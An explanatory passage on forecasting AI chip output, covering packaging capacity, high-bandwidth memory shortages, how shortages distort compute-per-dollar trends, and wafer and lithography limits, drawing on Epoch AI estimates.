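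We can check Dean's numbers against these capacity figures. A packaging wafer carries about 27 H100s, or Blackwell chips with roughly the same total compute. If capacity averages 85,000 wafers a month in 2026 and AI chips take 80 to 85 per cent of it, the year's output is equivalent to 22 million to 23 million H100s, compared with his forecast of 25 million. This estimate doesn't account for failed packages, which would lower it, or for newer chips with more compute per wafer, which would raise it.

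#### From packaging to memory

A chip needs processor dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, so the scarcest of the three determines how many chips companies can build. Packaging was the scarcest in late 2024 and early 2025, but memory became scarcer as TSMC added packaging lines. Epoch AI attributes the change partly to rising US demand for chips with more memory. Chinese customers had also been large buyers of HBM. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024, before new US export controls closed off that market. By the second half of 2025, the four largest US chip designers were using nearly all of the world's HBM, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

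When memory is the limit, a forecast should multiply the memory supply by the compute that each gigabyte supports. A B200 can perform about 23 trillion eight-bit operations per second for each gigabyte of HBM, and a GB300 about 17 trillion. If Nvidia used a fixed supply of memory to build GB300s instead of B200s, total peak compute would be about a quarter lower. A forecast based on the trend in compute per chip would not show this loss, because each GB300 is slightly faster than a B200.

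#### How a shortage raises prices

Suppose a packaging line can finish 100,000 chips a month at a production cost of $6,000 each, and buyers want exactly that many at $30,000. Demand then rises to 150,000 a month at that price. The manufacturer can't increase output right away, since a major upgrade of an existing chip factory takes about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The seller raises the price to $40,000, and buyers again want 100,000.

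Buyers now pay a third more for the same number of chips. Production cost hasn't changed, but compute per dollar of purchase price has fallen by 25 per cent. When the new line opens and the price returns to $30,000, compute per dollar will rise by a third even though the chip hasn't improved. A forecaster who fits a trend to those two years will mistake the end of the shortage for technical progress.

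The dollar method therefore works badly during a shortage. It treats spending and compute per dollar as independent, but the price of compute rises when all buyers spend more at once. If total spending rises by 50 per cent and supply by 20 per cent, each unit of compute costs 25 per cent more. The area method avoids this problem but can overstate growth when chips are plentiful and buyers lack money. Training compute can't exceed either method's limit, so the lower estimate is usually safer.

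If memory makers raise their prices during a shortage, Nvidia's production cost goes up, but the increase is extra profit for the memory makers and can disappear when supply catches up.

#### When wafers run short

The wafers for processor dies have been easier to get, because the four largest designers used only about 12 per cent of them in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most of the rest went into products such as phones and computers, so AI companies could get more by outbidding other customers, without waiting for new factories. Adding a second die therefore made sense, because these wafers were the one input that wasn't scarce.

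That room is shrinking as AI chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. If all the wafers the four designers used in 2025 had been 3-nanometre, they would have taken up roughly 30 per cent of the world's output on that process. Dean expected wafer supply to slow growth in chip production after 2027, from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on unpublished work by the AI 2027 team, expects a similar slowdown. It measures compute by data centres' electric power use and projects that yearly growth will fall from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031. The main constraint in that forecast is the supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Packaging can't relieve a shortage of those machines, because each extra die has to go through them too.
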